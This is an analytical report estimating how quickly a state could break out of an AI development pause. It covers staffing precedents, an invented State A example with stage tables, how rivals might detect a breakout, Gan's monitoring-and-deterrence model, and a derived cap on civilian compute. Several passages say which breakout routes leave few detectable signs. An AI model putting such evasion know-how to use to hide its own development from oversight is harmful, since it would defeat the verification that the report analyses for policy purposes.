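
### How long new teams have taken

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July, with 11 co-founders from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its first model, Grok 1, appeared that November and was well behind the best models. Grok 2, which xAI trained on rented chips, came close to them in August 2024. By then xAI had also built Colossus 1, a computing cluster that began training in July 2024. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which briefly led a popular public ranking.

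Meta began its recruitment drive after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. In June it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, hired Wang and announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves*, an automated scan of web reports, found six OpenAI researchers who reportedly joined Meta in July. In August researchers moved the other way, from Meta to OpenAI. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was close to the best models on many tests but behind them in coding.

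Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain is a better guide to what happens when a state combines existing teams. Google announced the merger in April 2023 and the resulting Gemini models that December, though some of the work on them may have started before the merger.

| Case | Start | First competitive result | Time | What it started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's merger | April 2023 | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | under 8 months | Two experienced teams and plenty of chips |
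| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Chips and part of a team |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 2, August 2024, or Grok 3, February 2025 | 17 or 23 months | A small group of founders |

An intact team that trained a new base model and then improved it might take five or six months, under the assumptions used for continued training. Meta took about three months longer, which is a reasonable first estimate of the extra time needed to build a new team around existing chips. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and all three companies chose their own staff, while a government would probably have less choice.

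### The Manhattan Project

The US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb 35 months later, in July 1945. An AI project would need less time, because commercial companies have already built the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's plants. More than 90% of that project's roughly $2 billion budget went on plants and nuclear material, and most of the roughly 125,000 people working on it in 1944 were building or operating the plants.

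The laboratory at Los Alamos is a closer parallel. The Army chose the site in November 1942, and the first scientists moved in the following spring, so gathering a team in one place took about five months. The country was at war, the government could draft people, and no rival employers were offering physicists millions. But today's researchers have already trained many models, whereas in 1942 nobody had built a bomb.

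The project also shows how readily a government can relax its own rules. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, two months before his team started the first nuclear reactor. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos for months before General Leslie Groves ordered his clearance in July 1943, over security officers' objections.

### What could slow the transfer

Security clearances are the most predictable delay. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work, and several said the process for Top Secret clearance is too slow. Harris and Harris propose a faster process and wider use of a program that gives foreign scientists limited access at national laboratories. They also expect strict security to slow the research itself. In an emergency, a government could let people start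 work while it vetted them, at a greater risk of leaks.

Foreign nationals are harder to replace. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier laboratory researchers were foreign-born. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules do not treat as foreign. Just Security explains that a company may need a separate license for each of the others, and must keep that person away from controlled work until the license arrives. There is no general exception for Chinese nationals. Officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A June 2026 presidential memorandum instead offered companies help with vetting.

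Splitting a team can also lose tacit knowledge, the skills that people have never written down. Harris and Harris report that researchers commonly believe a single insight, explained in ten minutes, could make training ten times as efficient. If so, a few recruits could bring a company's best ideas with them. But running a huge cluster takes skills that Meta's engineers built up over years, and a newcomer could not learn all of them in a conversation. A state would therefore lose the least knowledge by taking whole teams and their software.

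Researchers might also refuse to join. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting the limits Anthropic had set for the Pentagon. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to back an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. The letters show that many staff care how governments use their work, but they are weak evidence of what those people would do in a crisis. The signatories selected themselves and gave up little by signing, and neither letter addressed whether they would join a state project. Some might join if they thought a rival was about to win.

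OpenAI's staff gave a stronger demonstration in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman was back within days. Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, but people who walked out of a state project might not have another employer waiting.

### When people matter more than chips

A project can't start its main training run until both its team and its chips are ready. xAI mostly had to wait for chips, and it had one of the best models in the world seven months after Colossus 1 began training. Meta had plenty of chips by the end of 2025 but was still waiting for its new team to produce results.

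The United States is closer to Meta's position. Even on the low estimate, its convertible chips could match the biggest training run of 2026 in about two weeks, so any months spent on recruitment would take up most of the schedule. On China's low estimate, the same run would take nearly five months, and more researchers could shorten that only by finding more efficient methods. Chinese companies already work with limited compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. Star researchers in the United States face the same limit when they leave to found companies. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that even the smartest approach needs billions of dollars of infrastructure.

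Automated AI research reduces the number of people a state needs. If AI let each researcher do the work of five, a project that once needed 1,000 people could manage with 200, or 2–4% of an experienced workforce of 5,000 to 10,000. Widespread refusal would then matter much less, because a small willing minority would be enough. But METR found at Anthropic that the most important parts of model training still depend on people. Until that changes, the few who direct this work will be harder to replace than before, and a state that failed to recruit them could still lose months.

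### Whether rivals would notice

Rivals would probably notice a large movement of researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Today's researchers are easier to follow. Their professional networks are often public, and Harris and Harris describe leaks from the laboratories as extremely common. When Meta hired researchers, reporters named individual recruits within weeks. Reporters also found out about China's travel limits, which Beijing had not announced.

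Such signs can be ambiguous. Meta's hiring resembled the start of a crash program but was ordinary competition. A contract with an existing company would produce fewer signs, because the same people would work in the same offices under new instructions. That is also the fastest way to staff a breakout, so a rival might not see researchers move before the work begins.

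## Combining the routes into one estimate

A state can break out by training a new model, by training an existing one further, or by using existing models for AI research. To get one estimate, an analyst lists the stages of each route, works out which stages can overlap, and takes the fastest route. For a hypothetical state with a million convertible chips and a willing laboratory, this gives about four and a half months, with a range of just over one month to more than seven.

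### Stages and how they overlap

Nuclear analysts have used this method for whole weapons programs as well as enrichment. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) divides a hypothetical program into about 200 tasks, with some 600 rules about their order. The longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, sets the length of the project. Other tasks have slack, so a short delay to one of them doesn't delay the project. In this model, extra resources speed up a task only until it reaches a minimum duration. The program took 338 weeks, and doubling every resource shortened it only to 260.

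An AI breakout has far fewer stages:

| Stage | When it can start | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Day 0 | Nothing, since it starts the clock |
| Moving staff | After the decision | Changing equipment |
| Changing equipment | After the decision | Moving staff, and experiments at other sites |
| Running the main job | When a team and enough chips are ready | Writing practice tasks for further training |
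| Further training | When a base model exists | Early tests |
| Testing | When the first saved copies exist | Training |
| Putting the model to use | When training ends | Final tests |

Three rules turn the stages into a total. Stages in sequence add up, parallel stages take as long as the slowest, and between alternative routes the fastest counts:

Time for a route = the longer of (staff, equipment) + main job + further training + putting the model to use

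Breakout time = the time for the fastest route

Each route includes only the stages it needs. Continued training, for example, has no pre-training run. Stages can also partly overlap. Epoch AI thinks developers could, with some engineering effort, add chips to a run that has already started, so a project need not wait for its last site before starting to train.

### An invented example

Suppose State A and its rivals froze their best models six months ago. State A's main laboratory has a commercial model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the largest run of 2026, and is willing to work for the government. The agreed danger threshold is the level of capability the same methods would reach with ten times the compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP. Research on methods has continued during the freeze. If it has cut compute needs at a rate of tenfold a year, a new run now needs 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach the threshold.

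Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would reach the threshold in a year. At Epoch AI's newer rates, fivefold a year for compute and tenfold for algorithms, it would take about seven months, so the example may overstate the time needed for continued training and automated research.

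State A has 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Between 0.6 and 1.6 million of them could be converted if the shares that are running, suitable for training and not needed for essential services match those assumed for the United States and China. The middle case assumes one million, running at 30% utilization.

The table gives times in days. A "measured" figure comes from observing a real project, an "estimated" one from a calculation or related cases, and an "assumed" one from judgment. Gan similarly labels the inputs to the pause model as assumed, fitted to a target or implied by the model.

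| Route and stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New training run* | | | | |
| Staff and equipment | 7 | 14 | 150 | Estimated |
| Pre-training | 76 | 122 | 203 | Estimated, from an assumed share of chips |
| Further training and tests | 30 | 60 | 90 | Estimated |
| Putting the model to use | 3 | 7 | 30 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **116** | **203** | **473** | |
| *Continued training* | | | | |
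| Staff and equipment | 3 | 14 | 30 | Assumed |
| Rounds of training and tests | 30 | 150 | 270 | Middle length measured, other lengths estimated, number of rounds assumed |
| Putting the model to use | 3 | 7 | 30 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **36** | **171** | **330** | |
| *Automated research* | | | | |
| Switching chips and staff | 1 | 7 | 14 | Assumed |
| Research, training and tests | 60 | 120 | 180 | Estimated |
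| Putting the model to use | 3 | 7 | 30 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **64** | **134** | **224** | |

The only measured figure is the 75 days for a round of continued training, which is close to the upper bound of 11 weeks for Cursor's Composer 2. Nobody knows how many such rounds equal a year of progress. The table assumes one 30-day round in the low case, two 75-day rounds in the middle case and three 90-day rounds in the high case.

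The high estimate for a new run is nearly 16 months, including 150 days to refit data centers that lack fast links. The pre-training time of 203 days is long but plausible, because Epoch AI calculates that a run stops being worthwhile at about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. After a new run, further training takes 60 days in the middle case instead of 75 because staff can write the practice tasks during pre-training.

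Automated research is the fastest route in the middle and high cases, and continued training is the fastest in the low case. State A's breakout time is therefore about 134 days, with a range of 36 to 224.

Taking the fastest of three middle estimates tends to overstate breakout time. If three independent routes each had an even chance of success by a certain day, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be seven in eight. But State A's routes are not independent. They share chips and staff, so pursuing all three at once would slow each one, and a problem with the laboratory would affect them all.

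The estimate could also be too short if it omits a stage. In an August 2026 AI Futures Project forecast, one forecaster allowed for this by setting a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations of how fast automated AI would advance. The forecaster's reason was that real AI research has many more interacting steps than the model. A similar minimum would lengthen State A's middle estimate by at least six weeks.

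### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time. Each cell gives the total in days for the slow case, then the fast case. A single number means the change does not affect that route.

| Input (slow / fast) | New run | Continued training | Automated research | Fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible chips: 0.6 million / 1.6 million | 284 / 157 | 204 / 152 | 185 / 100 | 185 / 100 |
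| Utilization: 20% / 40% | 264 / 173 | 196 / 159 | 173 / 112 | 173 / 112 |
| Algorithmic efficiency: low / high | 354 / 136 | 171 | 194 / 86 | 171 / 86 |
| Starting model: six months worse / better | 203 | 246 / 96 | 194 / 74 | 194 / 74 |
| Preparation: little / thorough | 339 / 159 | 276 / 67 | 157 / 127 | 157 / 67 |

The chip and utilization rows assume that computing takes 25 days of each 75-day round of continued training. For automated research, they use an AI Futures Project estimate, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. For the new run, the efficiency row uses progress of twofold and fiftyfold a year since the freeze. For automated research, it uses two and five times the normal pace of research.

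The starting model changes the final estimate by 120 days, more than any other input, and is one of the hardest inputs for a rival to check, since the best model may be unreleased. Its real effect is probably larger than the table shows. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that better models also speed up research on their successors, so the last part of the progress toward a dangerous capability takes less time than the part before it. However, the delay from a poor starting model is limited, because State A could train a new model from scratch and reach the threshold in about 203 days.

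For a new run, algorithmic efficiency matters most, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its results for three model families range from no progress to fiftyfold. At sixfold, State A's pre-training would take 158 days instead of 122.

Because the gains may also depend on the size of the run, an analyst should use rates from runs close in size to the one in the estimate. An earlier study put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

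Thorough preparation helps continued training most, because a laboratory that has already written its practice tasks could finish each round in a month. In the unprepared case for a new run, refitting data centers takes 150 days, and experiments that the laboratory has not yet done take another 122. If the laboratory runs those experiments on other chips during the refit, the two stages together take 150 days under the rule for parallel stages, instead of 272.

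Changing one input at a time misses the effect of combinations. If State A had both a better starting model and thorough preparation, it would need only one 30-day round of continued training and could finish in 37 days. A Monte Carlo simulation includes such combinations by drawing all the inputs at random many thousands of times and recording the spread of results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used this method to test whether automated research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. It did in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training,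 so it cannot show how much a shortage of compute for either would slow a breakout. The results suggest that better data on efficiency would improve estimates for automated research as well as for new runs.

### Common errors in breakout estimates

Counting every chip as convertible is one error that makes breakout look faster than it would be. An analyst who does this puts a national total, often from sales data, straight into the run-time formula. For State A's 2.4 million chips, the formula would then give a pre-training time of 51 days instead of 122. A careful analyst states what share of the chips the estimate excludes and why.

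Timing only the training run has a similar effect. Estimates with this problem usually divide FLOP by chip speed and add no time for the work before and after the run. For example, 16 H100s need a week to reach the monitoring limit of Scher and colleagues, but that week is not the length of a whole project. Finke's four-month notice period is also based on a single stage, construction.

Experiments are easy to overlook too. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The nuclear model by Harney and colleagues illustrates how much leaving out one part of the work can shorten an estimate. In that model, a program that began with 300 kg of stolen highly enriched uranium still needed 208 weeks to produce its first weapons.

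An estimate that ignores lawful preparation makes breakout look too slow. It assumes the state starts with an empty site or an inexperienced team, or it leaves out what the state already has on the day of the decision. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster work. Forethought describes a more extreme case under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A state that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once.

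Old efficiency figures also make breakout look too slow. A sign of this error is a FLOP threshold with no date, or with an old date and no adjustment. Scher and colleagues say that the amounts of hardware they consider safe are for algorithms from mid-2025. By December 2026, the same hardware could do the work of about five times as much hardware if algorithmic efficiency had risen threefold a year, or 32 times as much if it had risen tenfold a year. In the example, leaving out six months of progress would raise State A's estimated pre-training time from 122 days to 386.

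Some of these errors shorten the estimate and others lengthen it, so the total can look plausible even when it contains several of them. An analyst judging a published figure should therefore check each stage as well as the result.

Giving a single number with no range is the easiest error to spot. *AI breakout time* does not divide a breakout into stages, but it allows for uncertainty. It recommends limits that give an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the true time will probably be at least one year. That margin covers an estimate up to three times the true time. State A's middle estimate of 134 days is almost four times its low estimate of 36 days, so even that margin would be slightly too small if the low estimate were correct.

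## Comparing breakout time with the time rivals need to respond

State A's breakout takes 134 days in the middle case. Suppose its rival, State B, has the delays assumed in the first invented example: 60 days to detect the project, 30 to decide on a response and 45 to carry it out. State B then finishes on day 135, one day after the breakout. Real delays are harder to estimate than breakout time because no government has yet detected an AI breakout or responded to one. But an analyst can work out which signs each route would leave and how soon a rival would have to notice them to respond in time.

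### What a rival could observe

Most research on detection is about whether outsiders can find a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites need unusually large cooling plants. They caution that this figure comes from a single study. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that treaty inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A state that deliberately hid a site would be harder to catch.

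These results have little bearing on a breakout that starts in tolerated data centers, since rivals already know where most of the large ones are. A breakout changes the work the chips do, but the building looks the same in satellite images, so a rival would have to look for indirect signs.

**Construction and purchases.** Adding fast links between racks to a site that lacks them takes months of deliveries and installation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers, which need many specialized parts besides chips. The same records could show a sudden large order for network equipment, though a site that already has the links would not need to place one.

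*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring power grids to find large AI sites. The amount of power a site uses proves little by itself, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw large, steady loads. A rival also usually needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. The rapid power pulses of a large training run are more distinctive. They would be strong evidence of a violation under an agreement that bans training, but weak evidence under MAIM, because a company training its next commercial model produces the same pulses.

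Worse customer service may be the quickest sign of a conversion, although it is not among the detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals. Suppose State A has 1.7 million chips running and takes a million of them for the project. If all the chips had been serving customers, customer capacity would fall by 59%. If half had been doing tolerated research, the project could take those first and would need only 150,000 from customer service, which would cut customer capacity by 18%. State B could notice slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices within days, though a popular new product can cause all three. A regime that moves research chips into customer service therefore makes a conversion easier to notice.

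Hiring individual researchers leaves a public trail, but contracting with an existing company leaves almost none. Staff can also reveal who ordered the work and why, which no sensor would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews as possible sources of information.

The table summarizes what each route would probably show. The entries are judgments.

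| Sign | New training run | Continued training | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and purchases | Many if sites need new links | Few | Almost none |
| Power use | Pulses for months | Pulses in some stages | Little change |
| Customer service | Large loss for months | Depends on the size of the run | Large loss from the first days |
| Staff moves | Many if the state builds a new team | Few if the developer cooperates | Few if the developer cooperates |

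Automated research is the fastest route in State A's middle case. A rival would have to rely mainly on lost service and human sources to detect it.

### The time to confirm, decide and act

A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, cited by Gan, distinguished collecting information about cheating from judging its significance and having countermeasures ready in time. A rival responding to an AI breakout would face the same tasks, and each takes time.

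How long confirmation takes depends partly on how much doubt a government will accept. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over inspections. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Governments watching for an AI breakout would also have to choose a standard of proof, and a stricter standard lengthens the detection delay.

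There is little evidence about how long rivals would take to decide on a response. Heinonen expected the IAEA's board to need a week or two after inspectors noticed an open Iranian violation, but sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's data centers is a much graver step. Gan tries delays of zero, one and two months between a finding and the response.

A rival could act quickly if it has already prepared. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber commands prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. But the attack might achieve too little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and that an AI developer can restore a saved copy of its model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped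 neither. If the first attack only delays the project, the rival has to judge the damage and try something stronger, so each step of MAIM's gradual escalation uses up warning time.

Subtracting the response time from the breakout time gives the last day on which a rival can learn of the project and still finish its response before breakout. The next table shows this day for each of State A's three routes, assuming the rival needs 75 days to decide and act.

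| Route | Low estimate | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | day 41 | day 128 | day 398 |
| Continued training | too late from the start | day 96 | day 255 |
| Automated research | too late from the start | day 59 | day 149 |

In two of the low cases, State B would be too late even if it learned of State A's decision the same day. Only a faster response or a slower breakout would help in those cases, not better monitoring.

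### The dispute over observation

In AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM requires better observation than either power can manage. Governments would mostly count chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that intelligence agencies cannot follow in time. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Spying on a rival's progress is also dangerous because it looks much like stealing its methods.

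Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney add that a rival could see a project clearly and still not know how to interpret it. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously calls for an attack. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how dangerous a model is. Because training a model is normal business today and bombing a data center is not, leaders would want to be very sure before they acted. This implies that deciding would take a long time even after quick detection.

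Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the danger would be greater without MAIM's talks and inspections. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

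A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments concedes that limited visibility and uncertain sabotage make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter argues that neither is a serious problem while frontier data centers are few and security is poor, but that states will eventually have to deal with both.

MAIM's defenders have a good case that an unmanaged race would be worse, but warning time could still be too short. Vague triggers probably slow the decision to respond, because officials must first agree that the rival has crossed one. Inspections would help most, but they are hard to obtain under MAIM. MIRI points out that the approach is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but it cannot reliably identify those projects without inspections.

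### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan avoids this circularity by assuming that both countries agree to pay for monitoring. The November 2026 model estimates how much monitoring an agreed pause would need and how long both countries would find it worth paying for. It starts with how quickly a follower could catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability, and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a share *d* of the remaining capability gap. Suppose the gap is G₀ when the leader stops.

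1. The gap G shrinks by a + d·G a month.
2. After t months it is G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)·e^(−d·t) − a/d.
3. It reaches zero when e^(d·t) = 1 + d·G₀/a.

Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/d) ln(1 + u), where u = d·G₀/a

The ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops is u. If u is 3.9, about 80% of the follower's progress at that point comes from diffusion.

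The raw lead is the time the follower would need to close the gap if it kept its starting speed, or G₀/(a + d·G₀). With u at 3.9 and d at about 13% a month, the raw lead is six months, but catching up takes 12. The follower slows down because the leader is standing still, so there is less left to learn from it as the gap shrinks. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

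This version assumes that the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as chips accumulate and AI helps with the work. Fitting that model gives 10.6% a month for d and 81% for diffusion's initial share, and catching up still takes 12 months.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the model, that takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power. But the follower could be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to respond if the follower sprinted.

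### Why the agreement has a clock

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the follower could do research twice as fast after a year. If it then breaks the agreement, it has more chips to close the same gap.

Monitoring has to deter cheating within that shrinking window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while its rival races gets 0.6. If p is the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own program, cheating doesn't pay when:

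p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which requires p to be at least 32%

If monitoring would detect a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, the probability of detecting it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m·w). For that probability to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

Each country must also gain more from the agreement than it loses to monitoring. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

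| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer accept the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all.

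The table assumes that a country can restart its program as soon as it finds cheating. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

Countries with similar resources have less time. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. State A's 134 days are also about 4.4 months. If the window were that short, Gan's payoffs would support an agreement only if monitoring were cheaper.

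Stopping breakouts would take far more monitoring than deterring them. To stop nine in ten at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much, and neither country in the example would pay for that.

### How far to trust the model

The month 18.9 result rests on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured diffusion's share of a follower's progress. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives a share of 94% for a raw lead of four months and 58% for a lead of eight.

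Gan calculates a shrinking window only for cheating by the follower and assumes a fixed 12 months for cheating by the leader. If the window for the leader's cheating also shrank, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive breakout, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

The most important limit is that overtaking the leader may not mean finishing first. In the base case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that does not respond and waits out all 36 months. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, reaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Overtaking is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

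The dates are uncertain, but any growth in the supply of chips during a pause would still shorten the time rivals have to respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence by sabotage is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

### What makes a threatened response credible

A threat deters only if the rival would prefer to carry it out when the time comes. In Gan's example, the threat is credible because restarting after a discovery has a payoff of 1.0, while waiting has a payoff of 0.6. Compared with waiting, restarting recovers a share of control over the future, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but extra development spending and danger reduce its payoff by 0.8.

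The leader's threat to race if the follower cheats is not credible when racing looks too dangerous. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks from the model's own scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

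A threat of sabotage is less credible than a threat to restart, because the target can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Forethought raises a related doubt about treaties that threaten to destroy data centers, because the wronged country might decide to keep its own data centers and race.

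The timing makes this worse, because sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, has to come before the rival succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which the winner dominates the loser in every field. A government that doubts its own resolve therefore cannot postpone the decision, and its rival may expect it to hesitate until it is too late.

### Acting on a false alarm

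Real monitors, unlike the ones Gan assumes, would make mistakes, and ordinary business can look like a breakout. In Arnold's hypothetical, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence. A foreign government could also have mistaken Meta's conversion of five data centers for the start of a state project.

Because breakouts are rare, even a good warning system could produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a breakout in any quarter, and the system raises an alarm in 80% of the quarters with a breakout and 5% of those without. An alarm then means a breakout only about 25% of the time. If a second, independent check of the same quality is also positive, the probability rises to 84%. But if that check takes 30 days and the government can wait only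 20, it must decide whether to attack after an alarm that is probably false, knowing that waiting for confirmation could be fatal.

Both sides would know this. Arnold warns of a spiral in which each side wants to strike first because it expects the other to strike at the first suspicion of a breakthrough. Shorter warning times make that fear more reasonable, even if neither government has decided to break out.

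The danger also depends on the response. Bombing a data center by mistake starts a conflict, whereas a country that restarts its own research by mistake can stop again, although its rival may have restarted too. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with milder steps, which can signal alarm before anyone does serious damage. This makes mistakes less harmful, but it works only if the rival has time to wait for an answer. In the middle case for automated research, State B would have that time only if it detected the project well before day 59.

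## Working out a cap on civilian compute

An analyst can derive a cap on civilian compute by running the breakout calculation backward, starting with the breakout time that rivals want and solving for the number of chips. Under one plausible set of assumptions, a state could keep about 130,000 convertible H100-equivalents if its breakout should take at least 180 days. The United States had between 3.5 and 10.3 million at the end of 2025. American negotiators used the same method to limit Iran to about 5,000 centrifuges. But Iran had no immediate need for more, whereas AI companies already use their chips to serve paying customers.

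### From warning time to a number of chips

In the first invented example, State B needed 60 days to detect a breakout and 75 to respond. With a margin of 45 days, it would want State A's breakout to take 180 days. Suppose State A needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of new training, takes 30 days to convert its data centers, and then runs the chips at 30% of their peak speed. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

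Largest convertible stock = FLOP needed ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time left for training)

180 − 30 = 150 days, or 12.96 million seconds

989 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 12.96 million = 3.85 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.85 × 10²¹) = about 130,000 chips

If State A could train throughout in the 8-bit format, which is twice as fast, the cap would be about 65,000.

The FLOP figure is the least certain input. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and companies have since run larger ones, so the figure here covers only the new training a project would need to cross the danger threshold, whatever model it starts from. A state with a very strong model might need a tenth as much. If the threshold is well beyond today's frontier, a project might need 10²⁸ FLOP.

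| New training needed | Cap for 90 days of breakout | 180 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,000 | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 325,000 | **130,000** | 58,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.5 million | 2.6 million | 1.2 million |

Two careful analysts who want the same 180-day breakout time could therefore propose caps that differ 200-fold. The cap also depends on how long conversion takes. If State A's sites lacked fast links and took 150 days to refit, only 30 days would remain for training, and the cap could rise to 650,000.

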